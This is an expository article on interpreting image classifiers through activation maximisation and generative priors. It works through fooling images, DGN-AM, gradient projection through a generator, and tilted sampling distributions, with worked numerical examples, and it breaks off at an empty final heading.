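# Using image generators to show what an image classifier has learned, and testing whether the pictures are faithful

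## Classifier features, activation maximisation and the need for a prior

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as dog breeds or chest diseases. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the scores fit a large collection of labelled pictures. The rules for telling the categories apart are somewhere in those weights, and no one wrote them down. These rules matter a good deal in medicine, because a classifier can do well on test images by relying on a confounder, which is something correlated with the label in the data but irrelevant to the disease, such as the mark of a particular scanner.

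To find out what an image classifier has learned, researchers can search an image generator, a network that produces lifelike images, for pictures that the classifier scores highly. They can also use the generator to edit a real picture until the classifier's score changes, which gives a counterfactual image. The results look realistic, and people read them as showing what the classifier relies on. Whether that reading is right depends on how much of each picture comes from the classifier and how much from the generator. An earlier approach used no generator, and its failures led researchers to add one.

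### What a classifier computes

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a classifier as some 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. In a typical network the first layer multiplies small patches of these numbers by its weights, adds up the products and sets any negative sums to zero. The second layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on through anything from a handful of layers to more than a hundred. Each number computed along the way is a unit, and the value it takes for a given image is its activation. (Many networks apply the same weights at every position in the image. Researchers then often pool the positions into one "channel" and treat the channel as the unit.)

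The last layer has one unit per category, whose activation is the class score $S_c$. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The probability of one class therefore depends on the scores of all the others, which will matter below.

People say a network has learned a feature when training leaves it with a unit whose activation rises with some visual property that nobody programmed it to detect. Google Research's post *Feature Visualization* (2017) described how such features build up in GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs (over a million pictures in 1,000 categories), from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. But a unit can respond to more than one property. The article announced in that post, *Feature Visualization* by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), shows a unit in the same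 network that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

### Where, and what

People ask two different things of an explanation. They may want to know where in this particular image the score came from. The usual tool for that is a saliency map, a heatmap that marks the pixels said to matter for one decision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a very simple recipe: for an image $I_0$, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel,

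$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

and shade each pixel by the size of its derivative. The bright pixels are the ones that need to change least to move the score most.

Feature visualisation creates a synthetic image to show what a unit responds to in general, over all images.

Saliency maps and feature visualisations do not substitute for each other. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a network that estimates age from faces. For three people of different ages, the saliency map marks the eye region every time, but the features behind the estimates differ: large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the person over sixty. The map does not show these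 differences. A feature visualisation may show that the network contains a wrinkle detector, but not whether wrinkles counted for a given face. Achtibat and colleagues also found that a high activation does not always go with a large contribution to the output, so even a perfect picture of what activates a unit is not by itself evidence that the classifier uses that unit.

### Searching among pixels

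The obvious way to learn what a unit responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. But photographs contain many things at once, so it can be unclear which one the unit is responding to. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, where either the bird or the branch could be the cause.

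Activation maximisation avoids this by building the image from scratch. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on image $x$. The search is for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

with the weights of the network held fixed. It starts from random pixels, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, and takes a small step uphill:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

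The derivative comes from backpropagation, which is also used to adjust the weights during training. The steps continue until the activation stops rising, but the peak they reach may not be the highest one.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation with one constraint. After each step, they rescaled the image to the average magnitude of the training examples so that the search could not raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. They trained their networks on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural-image patches of 12 by 12. For each unit, they ran the search from nine random starting images and were surprised that it usually produced about the same pattern. The patterns also looked interpretable, so the method seemed to work at this scale.

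Simonyan and colleagues then applied activation maximisation to the class scores of an ImageNet classifier. They maximised $S_c(I) - \lambda\lVert I\rVert_2^2$, the score for class $c$ on image $I$ minus a penalty for extreme pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the softmax probability because the search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, without adding anything of the wanted class to the image. The resulting images contained recognisable fragments, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but looked nothing like photographs.

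Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a high score does not guarantee a recognisable image. They replicated the gradient search on AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier of the time, and obtained mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. They also evolved images without gradients, by repeatedly making random mutations and keeping any image that beat the previous record for some class probability. On a network for handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images for each of the ten digits that looked like static but scored at least 99.99%. ImageNet was harder, and when every pixel mutated independently, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 categories passed 99%. An encoding that favoured symmetry and repetition reached a median of 88.11%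 after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs, but a person could not have named the pictures without seeing the labels.

These fooling images contain cues that the classifiers respond to. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat one motif, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the score a little. About 64% of the images evolved on one ImageNet network received the same top label from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. The images contain just enough cues to separate one category from the other 999, and the process that produced them did not reward including the rest of the object.

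Nguyen and colleagues offered, as a leading hypothesis, an explanation that underlies most of the later work. A classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but not $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, the region classified as "starfish" can be vastly larger than the region where photographs of starfish lie, and nothing keeps an uphill search in the smaller region. A model that also represented $p(x)$ could discount the odd images, but they noted that in 2014 no such model scaled to pictures as large and varied as ImageNet's.

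They also tried retraining the networks with the fooling images as an extra category. Fifteen rounds of this made no difference for the digit network. The ImageNet network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because patterned images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

Researchers only partly understand why the gradient search in particular ends in fine-grained noise. Olah and colleagues point to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. These layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the search adds to the image at every step.

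### Priors written by hand

The remedy is to restrict the search, most often with a penalty $R$:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big)$$

The penalty acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are likely. For some years researchers wrote these assumptions by hand. The squared-magnitude penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, for example, suppresses extreme pixel values. Penalising total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, suppresses speckle. Blurring the image slightly at each step also suppresses speckle, because it damps fine detail more than coarse. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of these methods and got clearer pictures than any one of the earlier attempts. However, Fel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*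 that penalties on fine detail remove real edges along with the noise. If a unit detects thin lines, blurring during the search may hide them.

Jitter shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. This suppresses noise that depends on exact pixel alignment and leaves edges mostly intact.

Olah and colleagues added a change of coordinates. They described the image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, using its Fourier coefficients scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and ran gradient ascent on those coefficients. The objective stays the same, but fine detail forms slowly, and only if the gradient consistently favours it. They could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. It gave them much cleaner pictures when combined with jitter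 of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees.

This toolkit is still in use. Fel and colleagues constrained the Fourier version by fixing the strength of each frequency to its average in natural images and letting the search change only the phase, or how the waves line up. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) calls this probably the latest addition to the family. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran a Fourier search on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image directly. Compared by eye, all four gave red-and-black spots for the ladybird class, though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. *SALVE* (2025) combines magnitude and total-variation penalties with random transformations, but targets features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. This second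 network re-describes a layer's activations as a small number of active components, in the hope of avoiding mixtures like the cat, fox and car unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) did the same inside an image generator, and one of its results is a good argument for synthesising images over browsing photographs. It reports a feature whose top-scoring dataset images had nothing visible in common, while the search produced diagonal compositions every time.

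The hand-written priors match the local statistics of photographs but do not supply overall structure, so an image for "bell pepper" may come out as pieces of shiny green skin scattered over the frame. Nguyen and colleagues point out in the 2019 survey that this result is ambiguous. The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or it may be easier for a search that changes pixels one by one to add another patch of skin than to assemble a whole pepper.

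This is often tolerable with photographs, since everyone knows what a pepper looks like. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, found fingers and hands in the pictures for "hammer" and "screw", and wire fencing in the picture for "llama", and easily recognised them as things that tend to appear alongside the object. Carloni also trained a network on a public collection of chest X-rays to tell male from female patients. It was right 79.79% of the time with only the last layer trained, and 95.81% with the whole network trained. The pictures were more abstract at the higher accuracy, and neither set was readable enough to show what the network had learned. Adding penalties designed for X-rays (left-right symmetry, a realistic spread of brightness, the grain typical of radiographs, the frequency content of an average chest film) generally did not help. The judgement of readability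 is Carloni's own, and the penalties were hard to balance, so better tuning might have improved the pictures.

### Priors learned from data

The alternative is to learn the prior from real images. A generator $G$ is a network that turns a latent code $h$, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, into an image $G(h)$ resembling the images it was trained on. The set of all possible codes is its latent space. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Either can serve as a generative prior, a learned model of which images are likely. The simplest method searches over codes instead of pixels to maximise $a(G(h))$, so each step changes the image as a whole and the result is always an image the generator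 can produce.

Using an image generator as the prior largely removes the noise, but it also puts a second trained network between the classifier and the reader. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that any prior that makes a picture legible is itself an interpretation, applied before anyone looks at the picture. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a scale from no restriction to selecting real photographs, and observe that with a strong learned prior it may be unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the prior.

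Realism is how closely an image resembles real images of its kind, while faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the classifier computes and uses. A fooling image is not realistic, but it accurately shows something the classifier scores at 99.99%, even though it is a poor guide to how the classifier treats ordinary photographs. An image can also be realistic but unfaithful, which is harder to notice. For one GoogLeNet unit, Olah and colleagues generated a picture that looks like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes, which suggests that the unit detects dog heads. When they generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes. The pictures all had the texture of fur, and the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. If a generator trained on photographs of dogs had drawn the first picture,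 it would probably have added a muzzle, ears and some grass, because fur in its training images nearly always belongs to a dog. The result would have looked more convincing but represented the unit less accurately.

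## Searching a generator's latent space

DGN-AM, short for deep generator network activation maximisation, searches uphill through latent codes instead of pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) joined two trained networks so that the generator's output became the classifier's input. Their default classifier was CaffeNet, an eight-layer network that is a minor variant of AlexNet. The generator turned a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels. The search changes only the code and keeps the weights of both networks fixed.

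A single search goes like this:

1. Choose a unit in the classifier, such as the class score for "candle", and a random starting code $h$.
2. Run the generator to get the image $G(h)$.
3. Run the classifier on the image and read the unit's activation, $a(G(h))$.
4. Compute by backpropagation how the activation would change with each pixel, then continue backwards through the generator to find how it would change with each number in the code.
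5. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and return to step 2.

A generator returns an image for any code at all, including codes unlike those it met in training, and such images need not look real. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) makes the same point about latent searches in general: ordinary gradient steps can leave the region of realistic images. DGN-AM restrains the search in two ways. It subtracts a small penalty on the length of the code,

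$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - \lambda\lVert h\rVert\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005,$$

and it clips every number in the code to a range between zero and three standard deviations. To find the standard deviations, Nguyen and colleagues ran real photographs through the layer of CaffeNet that the codes imitate. The lower limit is zero because that layer has no negative outputs.

Clipping improved the pictures substantially. However, it treats the 4,096 numbers one at a time, so it cannot exclude a combination of values that no photograph would produce. (A successor, Plug and Play Generative Networks, uses a learned model of plausible codes instead.)

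The remaining settings were the penalty weight, the number of steps and the step size. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations and kept the ones whose pictures looked best. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was, so they could not have used activation to choose the settings. Both the generator and the chosen settings therefore bias the pictures towards realism.

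### What the generator does to the gradient

The generator affects the search most in step 4. Let $g$ be the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which is all that a pixel search would use. Let $J$ be the generator's Jacobian, a table with one row per pixel value and one column per number in the code, where each entry gives the change in that pixel value for a small increase in that number. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is

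$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial h} = J^\top g.$$

A step of size $\epsilon$ along this gradient changes the image by approximately

$$\Delta x \approx \epsilon\, J J^\top g,$$

while a pixel search would change it by $\epsilon g$. Any part of $g$ that is perpendicular to every column of $J$ becomes zero when multiplied by $J^\top$. In other words, if the classifier would reward a change that the generator cannot make, the search never learns about it.

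A two-pixel image with pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$ is enough to show the effect. Zero is mid-grey, positive values are brighter and negative values are darker. The classifier's score is $3x_1 - x_2$, so brightness in the first pixel counts in favour of the class and brightness in the second counts against it. Both searches subtract a quarter of the image's squared length, $\tfrac14(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, from the score to keep the pixel values finite.

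The pixel search maximises

$$3x_1 - x_2 - \tfrac14(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $3 - x_1/2 = 0$ and $-1 - x_2/2 = 0$, so the image is $(6, -2)$, with a score of 20. The first pixel is bright and the second is dark, matching the signs of their weights.

We now add a generator that takes a single number $z$ as its code and can only produce the image $(z, z)$, perhaps because the two pixels were equally bright in all its training images. The score is $3z - z = 2z$ and the penalty is $z^2/2$, so the score minus the penalty is highest when $2 - z = 0$. This gives the image $(2, 2)$, with a score of 4. The second pixel has become brighter, even though its brightness lowers the classifier's score.

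Here $g = (3, -1)$ and $J$ is the single column $(1, 1)$, so $J^\top g = 3 - 1 = 2$. This is positive because the gain from the first pixel outweighs the loss from the second. We can also split the gradient into a part that the generator can follow and a part that it cannot:

$$(3, -1) = (1, 1) + (2, -2).$$

The second part disappears, since $J^\top(2, -2) = 0$. It contained the information that the second pixel should get darker.

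Anyone who saw only the image $(2, 2)$ would conclude that the classifier looks for two bright pixels. The error is easy to find by editing the image directly, without the generator. Resetting the second pixel to zero raises the score from 4 to 6.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture synthesised for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. But if the generator cannot easily produce a mower without grass, the grass may appear even if it slightly lowers the unit's activation, as can also happen in real images.

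In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a case where they checked generated pictures against a real photograph. They used DGN-AM to search for images that a captioning network would caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the search returned branches and trees with no birds. This suggested that the network relies on the branch. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird, which confirmed the finding without using a generator.

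*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025), which studies how to recover private training images from face classifiers, measured how much of a classifier's gradient a realistic generator discards. The measure is the length of the part of the gradient that lies in directions the generator can follow, divided by the length of the whole gradient. A random direction would score about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a code of $k$ numbers and an image of $d$ pixel values, or about 0.16 for DGN-AM's 4,096-number code and 154,587 pixel values. With both GANs tested, the classifiers' gradients scored only slightly above the random level, and stayed there while the classifier's confidence in the target class rose.

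Peng and colleagues describe the discarded part as noise that the generator filters out. Much of it probably is noise, since a plain pixel search produces static. But the geometry alone is not enough to distinguish noise from information. In the two-pixel example, the discarded part is twice as long as the surviving part, and all of it reflects how the classifier computes its score.

A second, smaller distortion is that $JJ^\top$ can change the lengths of the directions the generator can follow. The exact projection of $(3, -1)$ onto the available direction is $(1, 1)$, but $JJ^\top g$ equals $(2, 2)$. Peng and colleagues note that $JJ^\top$ is an exact projection only if the columns of $J$ are perpendicular and of unit length. Otherwise it multiplies each available direction by the square of a singular value of $J$, which measures how far the image moves when the code moves one unit in the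 matching direction. If two changes would raise the classifier's score equally, the one the generator makes more readily will therefore develop faster during the search. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) uses the squared singular values to map how a generator responds to changes in its code.

This second distortion can be corrected. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that a gradient step on the code matches a gradient step along the surface of images the generator can produce, up to terms in the square of the step size. The proof requires a smooth, invertible generator and matching measures of distance in the code and image spaces. But the search still stays on that surface, so it would still return two equally bright pixels in the example.

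### A generator trained to invert the classifier

What a generator can produce depends on how it was trained, and the one in DGN-AM had an unusual training. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, wanted to reconstruct photographs from the activations they cause inside CaffeNet. They ran a photograph $x$ through CaffeNet up to a chosen layer, took the activations there as the code $h = E(x)$, and trained the generator to recover the photograph from the code. The training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

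$$\lambda_{\text{img}}\lVert G(h) - x\rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{feat}}\lVert C(G(h)) - C(x)\rVert^2 - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\log D(G(h))$$

The first is a reconstruction loss, which compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second is a feature loss, which compares the activations the two images produce in a comparison network $C$, usually CaffeNet again, up to its fifth convolutional layer. The third is the adversarial loss used in GANs, in which $D$ is the second network's estimate of the probability that an image is real.

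Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the losses in turn to see what each contributed. With the pixel loss alone, the reconstructions were blurry, because the code does not record exactly where every detail was and the generator averages over the possibilities. Adding only the adversarial loss made them sharp, but the objects were not the ones in the original photograph, because any natural-looking picture that roughly matched the blur would satisfy that loss. With the feature loss but no adversarial loss, the images were noisy. The pixel loss was mainly a convenience that made training less sensitive to its settings.

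In the default version of DGN-AM, CaffeNet supplies the codes, helps train the generator and is also the classifier under study, so the prior is not independent of the classifier. The generator has learned which visible details produce which activations in CaffeNet, and it has learned to add plausible detail where the activations don't determine what the image should show.

It also differs from an ordinary GAN generator, which learns to turn random noise from a known distribution into images. This generator was trained only on codes computed from photographs, and its training did not specify how those codes should be distributed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call it close to a generative model but not truly one, and had to set limits on the codes by hand.

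### Which layer the codes come from

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained generators for several layers of CaffeNet, and Nguyen and colleagues compared four of them in DGN-AM. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers usually produced pictures of the same fragment repeated. Codes from the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, produced coherent objects, and the pictures from fc6 looked best.

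The lower layer makes a worse space to search, but it preserves more of the photograph in reconstruction. Dosovitskiy and Brox expressed the pixel error of reconstructions as a percentage of the average distance between two unrelated test images. The error was 43% for codes from the fifth convolutional layer, 55% for fc6 and 61% for fc7.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the source of the code. In reconstruction, the code comes from a real photograph, so its parts already agree with one another. A search has to create the whole code from scratch. In a convolutional layer, each number describes only a small region, and the search adjusts the regions separately, so nothing controls whether the picture contains one robin or four. Each number in a fully connected layer depends on the entire image, so it can carry information about the number, size and position of objects.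 Another possible reason is that convolutional codes are much longer and so harder to search. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison of layers can't distinguish between them.

Because the pictures were coherent, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that even CaffeNet's last layer captures the overall structure of objects, contrary to the 2014 hypothesis that such classifiers often learn only distinctive fragments. This conclusion requires the structure to come from the classifier and not from the generator. They examined that question separately, using classifiers trained on altered photographs. They also checked whether the generator was reproducing its training images. For a sample of pictures, they found the closest training photographs of the same class, measured by pixels and by the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers, and saw no evidence of copying.

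### Other classifiers

Training a new generator for every classifier takes a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tried the fc6 generator on classifiers it had not been built for. It worked well for a network with nearly the same design as CaffeNet that had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene from the MIT Places collection instead of objects. The pictures were decent but less sharp for a network that recognises 101 human activities in video frames. That network had a heavily modified design and had learned from a different kind of image, and either difference could be the reason.

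Nguyen and colleagues then kept the training images the same and changed the classifier's architecture. GoogLeNet, with 22 layers, gave worse pictures than CaffeNet, and a 50-layer ResNet gave worse ones still. Quality fell as the architecture became less like the encoder's. But the classifiers also became deeper in the same order, and they could not rule out that the pictures got worse because the gradient deteriorates when passing through more layers.

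Picture quality is a poor measure of a classifier's quality when the architectures differ. ResNet was the more accurate of the two newer networks but had the worse pictures. Within a single architecture, picture quality and accuracy were somewhat related. Two CaffeNets trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet, which reached validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, gave recognisable but poorer pictures than the fully trained one at 57.4%. But the classes that the full network recognised least accurately had pictures as good as those of the classes it recognised best. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to near-duplicate categories such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

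This makes it hard to compare two architectures by their pictures, since a visible difference may come from how well each one matches the generator. The 2019 survey still lists such comparisons as an open problem and reports that each architecture tends to need its own search settings.

### What to maximise, and from where

DGN-AM normally maximises the class score before the softmax. A picture that raises the score for "hartebeest" will probably raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the impala score may end up higher. The picture then doesn't show what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala.

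Maximising the probability $P_c$ would take the other classes into account, but its gradient is awkward to use:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

At the start of a search on a classifier with 1,000 classes, $P_c$ may be around 0.001, which shrinks the gradient by a factor of a thousand. This could also explain why earlier researchers got poor results with probabilities. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of the probability, because its gradient is the bracket alone. The bracket approaches zero as $P_c$ approaches one, so the search slows down once the classifier is nearly certain.

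In a preliminary trial of the softmax target with DGN-AM, the pictures for Indian and African elephants showed distinct patterns, which Nguyen and colleagues could not fully interpret. The pictures made from the raw scores were almost indistinguishable from each other.

The search can also target hidden units, usually through their raw activations. Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's pictures of CaffeNet's hidden units with pictures made using hand-written priors. Both sets of pictures often showed the same feature for a given unit. DGN-AM gave more realistic colour and texture but did badly on human and animal faces. For the scene classifier, they could check the generated pictures against labels that people had already given to the regions of real photographs that activated units in its fifth layer. The pictures led to the same conclusions as the labels and sometimes added to them.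 For example, a unit labelled as detecting television screens also responded to the people on the screen.

Since the search may stop at a local peak, one picture is not enough for any of these targets. Nguyen and colleagues ran several searches per unit, each from a different random code. But agreement between the results is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing, because according to the survey, DGN-AM's pictures have limited variety and resemble the few real photographs that activate the unit most.

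Maximising two units together can produce more variety. A penalty on the difference between their activations keeps the optimisation from favouring the easier one. Combining "prison" with "candles" in this way produced a prison at night.

### Selecting pictures automatically

Choosing the settings by eye is slow, subjective and hard to repeat for thousands of units. *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks* (Mishra, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) proposed a numerical criterion for choosing them and tested it on sound. The classifier in the study predicts whether a short excerpt of music contains singing. Its input is a spectrogram, an image of the energy at each pitch over time, so the same search methods apply.

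They used an ordinary GAN generator, trained on pop music without reference to the classifier. Its code $z$ consists of 128 random numbers from a normal distribution with density $p(z)$, and the search maximises

$$a(G(z)) + \lambda \log p(z).$$

For a standard normal distribution, $\log p(z)$ is a constant minus half the squared length of $z$, so this again penalizes long codes, but the penalty now comes from how the generator was trained. Mishra and colleagues use it to approximate how likely the spectrogram itself is, which is accurate only if the generator stretches its latent space by about the same amount everywhere. They used the output before the final sigmoid (the two-class counterpart of the softmax) as the target, because the probability reached zero or one within a few steps and the gradient vanished.

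To rate a combination of settings, they generated 50 examples from 50 random starts and recorded the activations. They also recorded the activations of the 50 real excerpts that activated the unit most. The rating compares the two groups by their means $\mu$ and standard deviations $s$:

$$D = (\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{gen}})^2 + (s_{\text{real}} - s_{\text{gen}})^2$$

A low value is good. The reasoning is that unrealistic examples often produce activations far above any in the data, while activations are too low when the prior constrains the search too much. If all the examples are alike, the spread of activations will be wrong.

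Mishra and colleagues rated 27 combinations. The best had a distance of 1.65, the median 35.9 and the worst 1,557.7. The worst combination took 1,000 large steps and reached activations of up to 78, and its spectrograms had peak energies about ten times those of real music. The best took 100 smaller steps. The four starting codes had activations between −3.5 and 1.6, which it raised to between 3.0 and 6.1. The results had stronger harmonics, less bass and fewer drum hits, as one would expect of singing.

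The criterion clearly detects a runaway search. It may not measure whether an explanation is interpretable, let alone faithful, because it uses only activations. An example made of static would get a perfect rating if the search stopped at the right activation level. Nguyen and colleagues' finding that activation and recognisability were uncorrelated is another reason for caution, although it concerned photographs and a different generator. The only support from human judgement is the researchers' own inspection of the best, median and worst settings and some initial listening.

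The winning setting also made only small changes to the spectrograms it started from. This keeps the examples varied and realistic, but most of their content was there before the classifier influenced them. Comparing each example with its starting point is therefore more informative than looking at it alone. Mishra and colleagues made a similar comparison by also minimising the activation from the same codes, which gave more bass and stronger drum hits.

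An independently trained generator should also work with other classifiers and other units without retraining, which would avoid DGN-AM's dependence on CaffeNet. Mishra and colleagues claim this advantage, but they tested only one output unit of one classifier.

### Searching over words

Newer methods in this line replace the GAN with a diffusion model and the latent code with a text prompt. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to fill in the blanks of a fixed sentence, passes the sentence to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and sends the classifier's gradient back through both models to change the words. It maximises raw activations for hidden units and log-probabilities for classes. With that objective alone, the gradient was too small by the time it reached the start of the chain for reliable progress, so *DEXTER* adds a second training signal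 that rewards words that have worked well so far.

A prompt of a few words is easy to read, but it further restricts the search to images that Stable Diffusion produces from short descriptions. A texture that has no name may be hard to find. Consistent with this, 100 participants in a study compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer, shown next to heatmaps of the regions the classifier attends to. DiffExplainer is an earlier diffusion-based method whose prompts are lists of numbers instead of words. Participants preferred DEXTER for matching the objects and context, and DiffExplainer for matching shape, texture and colour.

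## Sampling images that are both likely and strongly activating

The searches described so far return one image per run, and researchers balance realism against activation largely by eye. Probability theory gives a more principled way to set this balance. We can define a new mix of the generator's images in which those that activate a unit are more common, then draw images at random from it.

Let $p(x)$ be the prior, meaning the probability of image $x$ under a model of realistic images, and let $s(x)$ be the unit's activation. The new mix is

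$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. $Z(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta s(x)}$ over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call $q$ a tilted version of $p$. At $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to images with high activations. For any two images,

$$\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}\; e^{\beta\,(s(x_1) - s(x_2))}.$$

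The first factor comes entirely from the generator and the second entirely from the unit.

### An example with three types of image

Suppose a generator produces pictures with no stripes, faint stripes or bold stripes, and that a unit's activation is 0, 1 or 2 respectively.

| Type of image | Prior | Activation | Share at $\beta = 1$ | Share at $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stripes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
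| Faint stripes | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Bold stripes | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

Multiplying the priors by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.90, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.219, gives the shares at $\beta = 1$ in the fourth column. At $\beta = 4$ the products are 0.90, 4.91 and 29.81. The average activation is 0.11 under the prior, 0.32 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.81 at $\beta = 4$.

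At $\beta = 1$, most of the pictures still have no stripes, even though the unit doesn't respond to such pictures at all, because the generator makes so many pictures without stripes.

If the generator never produces bold stripes, their weight is $0 \times e^{2\beta}$, which is zero for every $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, nearly all the samples show faint stripes, and a viewer would conclude that the unit responds most to faint stripes. If the generator produces bold stripes once in a million images, $\beta$ has to exceed 11 before they are as common as faint ones among the samples.

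### Why tilt the prior in this way

There are many other ways to make activating images more common. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, justify this one by how little it disturbs the prior. They measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when $q$ includes images that $p$ rules out. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the tilted one has the smallest divergence from the prior.

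The proof is short. Write $q_\beta$ for the tilted distribution and $q$ for any other. Since $\log(q_\beta/p) = \beta s - \log Z(\beta)$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] - \log Z(\beta),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q[s]$ is the average activation under $q$. If we fix that average, the last two terms are the same for every candidate. The first term is never negative and reaches zero only when $q$ is $q_\beta$.

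In the example, the mix at $\beta = 1$ has an average activation of 0.32 and a divergence of 0.12. A mix of 68% plain and 32% faintly striped images has the same average activation but a divergence of 0.22. A mix of 84% plain and 16% boldly striped images also has the same average activation, with a divergence of 0.39.

Showing people the photographs that activate a unit most is roughly equivalent to setting a threshold and discarding everything below it. If we keep only images with an activation above zero, 90% have faint stripes and 10% have bold ones, with an average activation of 1.1 and a divergence of 2.30. Most of these images barely passed the threshold, an effect that Zhou and colleagues call boundary bias. A tilt with the same average activation has a divergence of 1.51 and gives 29% plain images, 32% faint and 39% bold. The tilted set has about four times as many images with bold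 stripes, but it also has many that leave the unit inactive, so viewers need to see the activation next to each picture.

Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean a high average activation and "interpretability" to mean closeness to natural images, though both words usually mean more than that. Pictures can activate a unit strongly and still mislead viewers about what it responds to, because they also contain whatever the generator tends to produce alongside the feature that activates the unit.

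### One maximum or many samples

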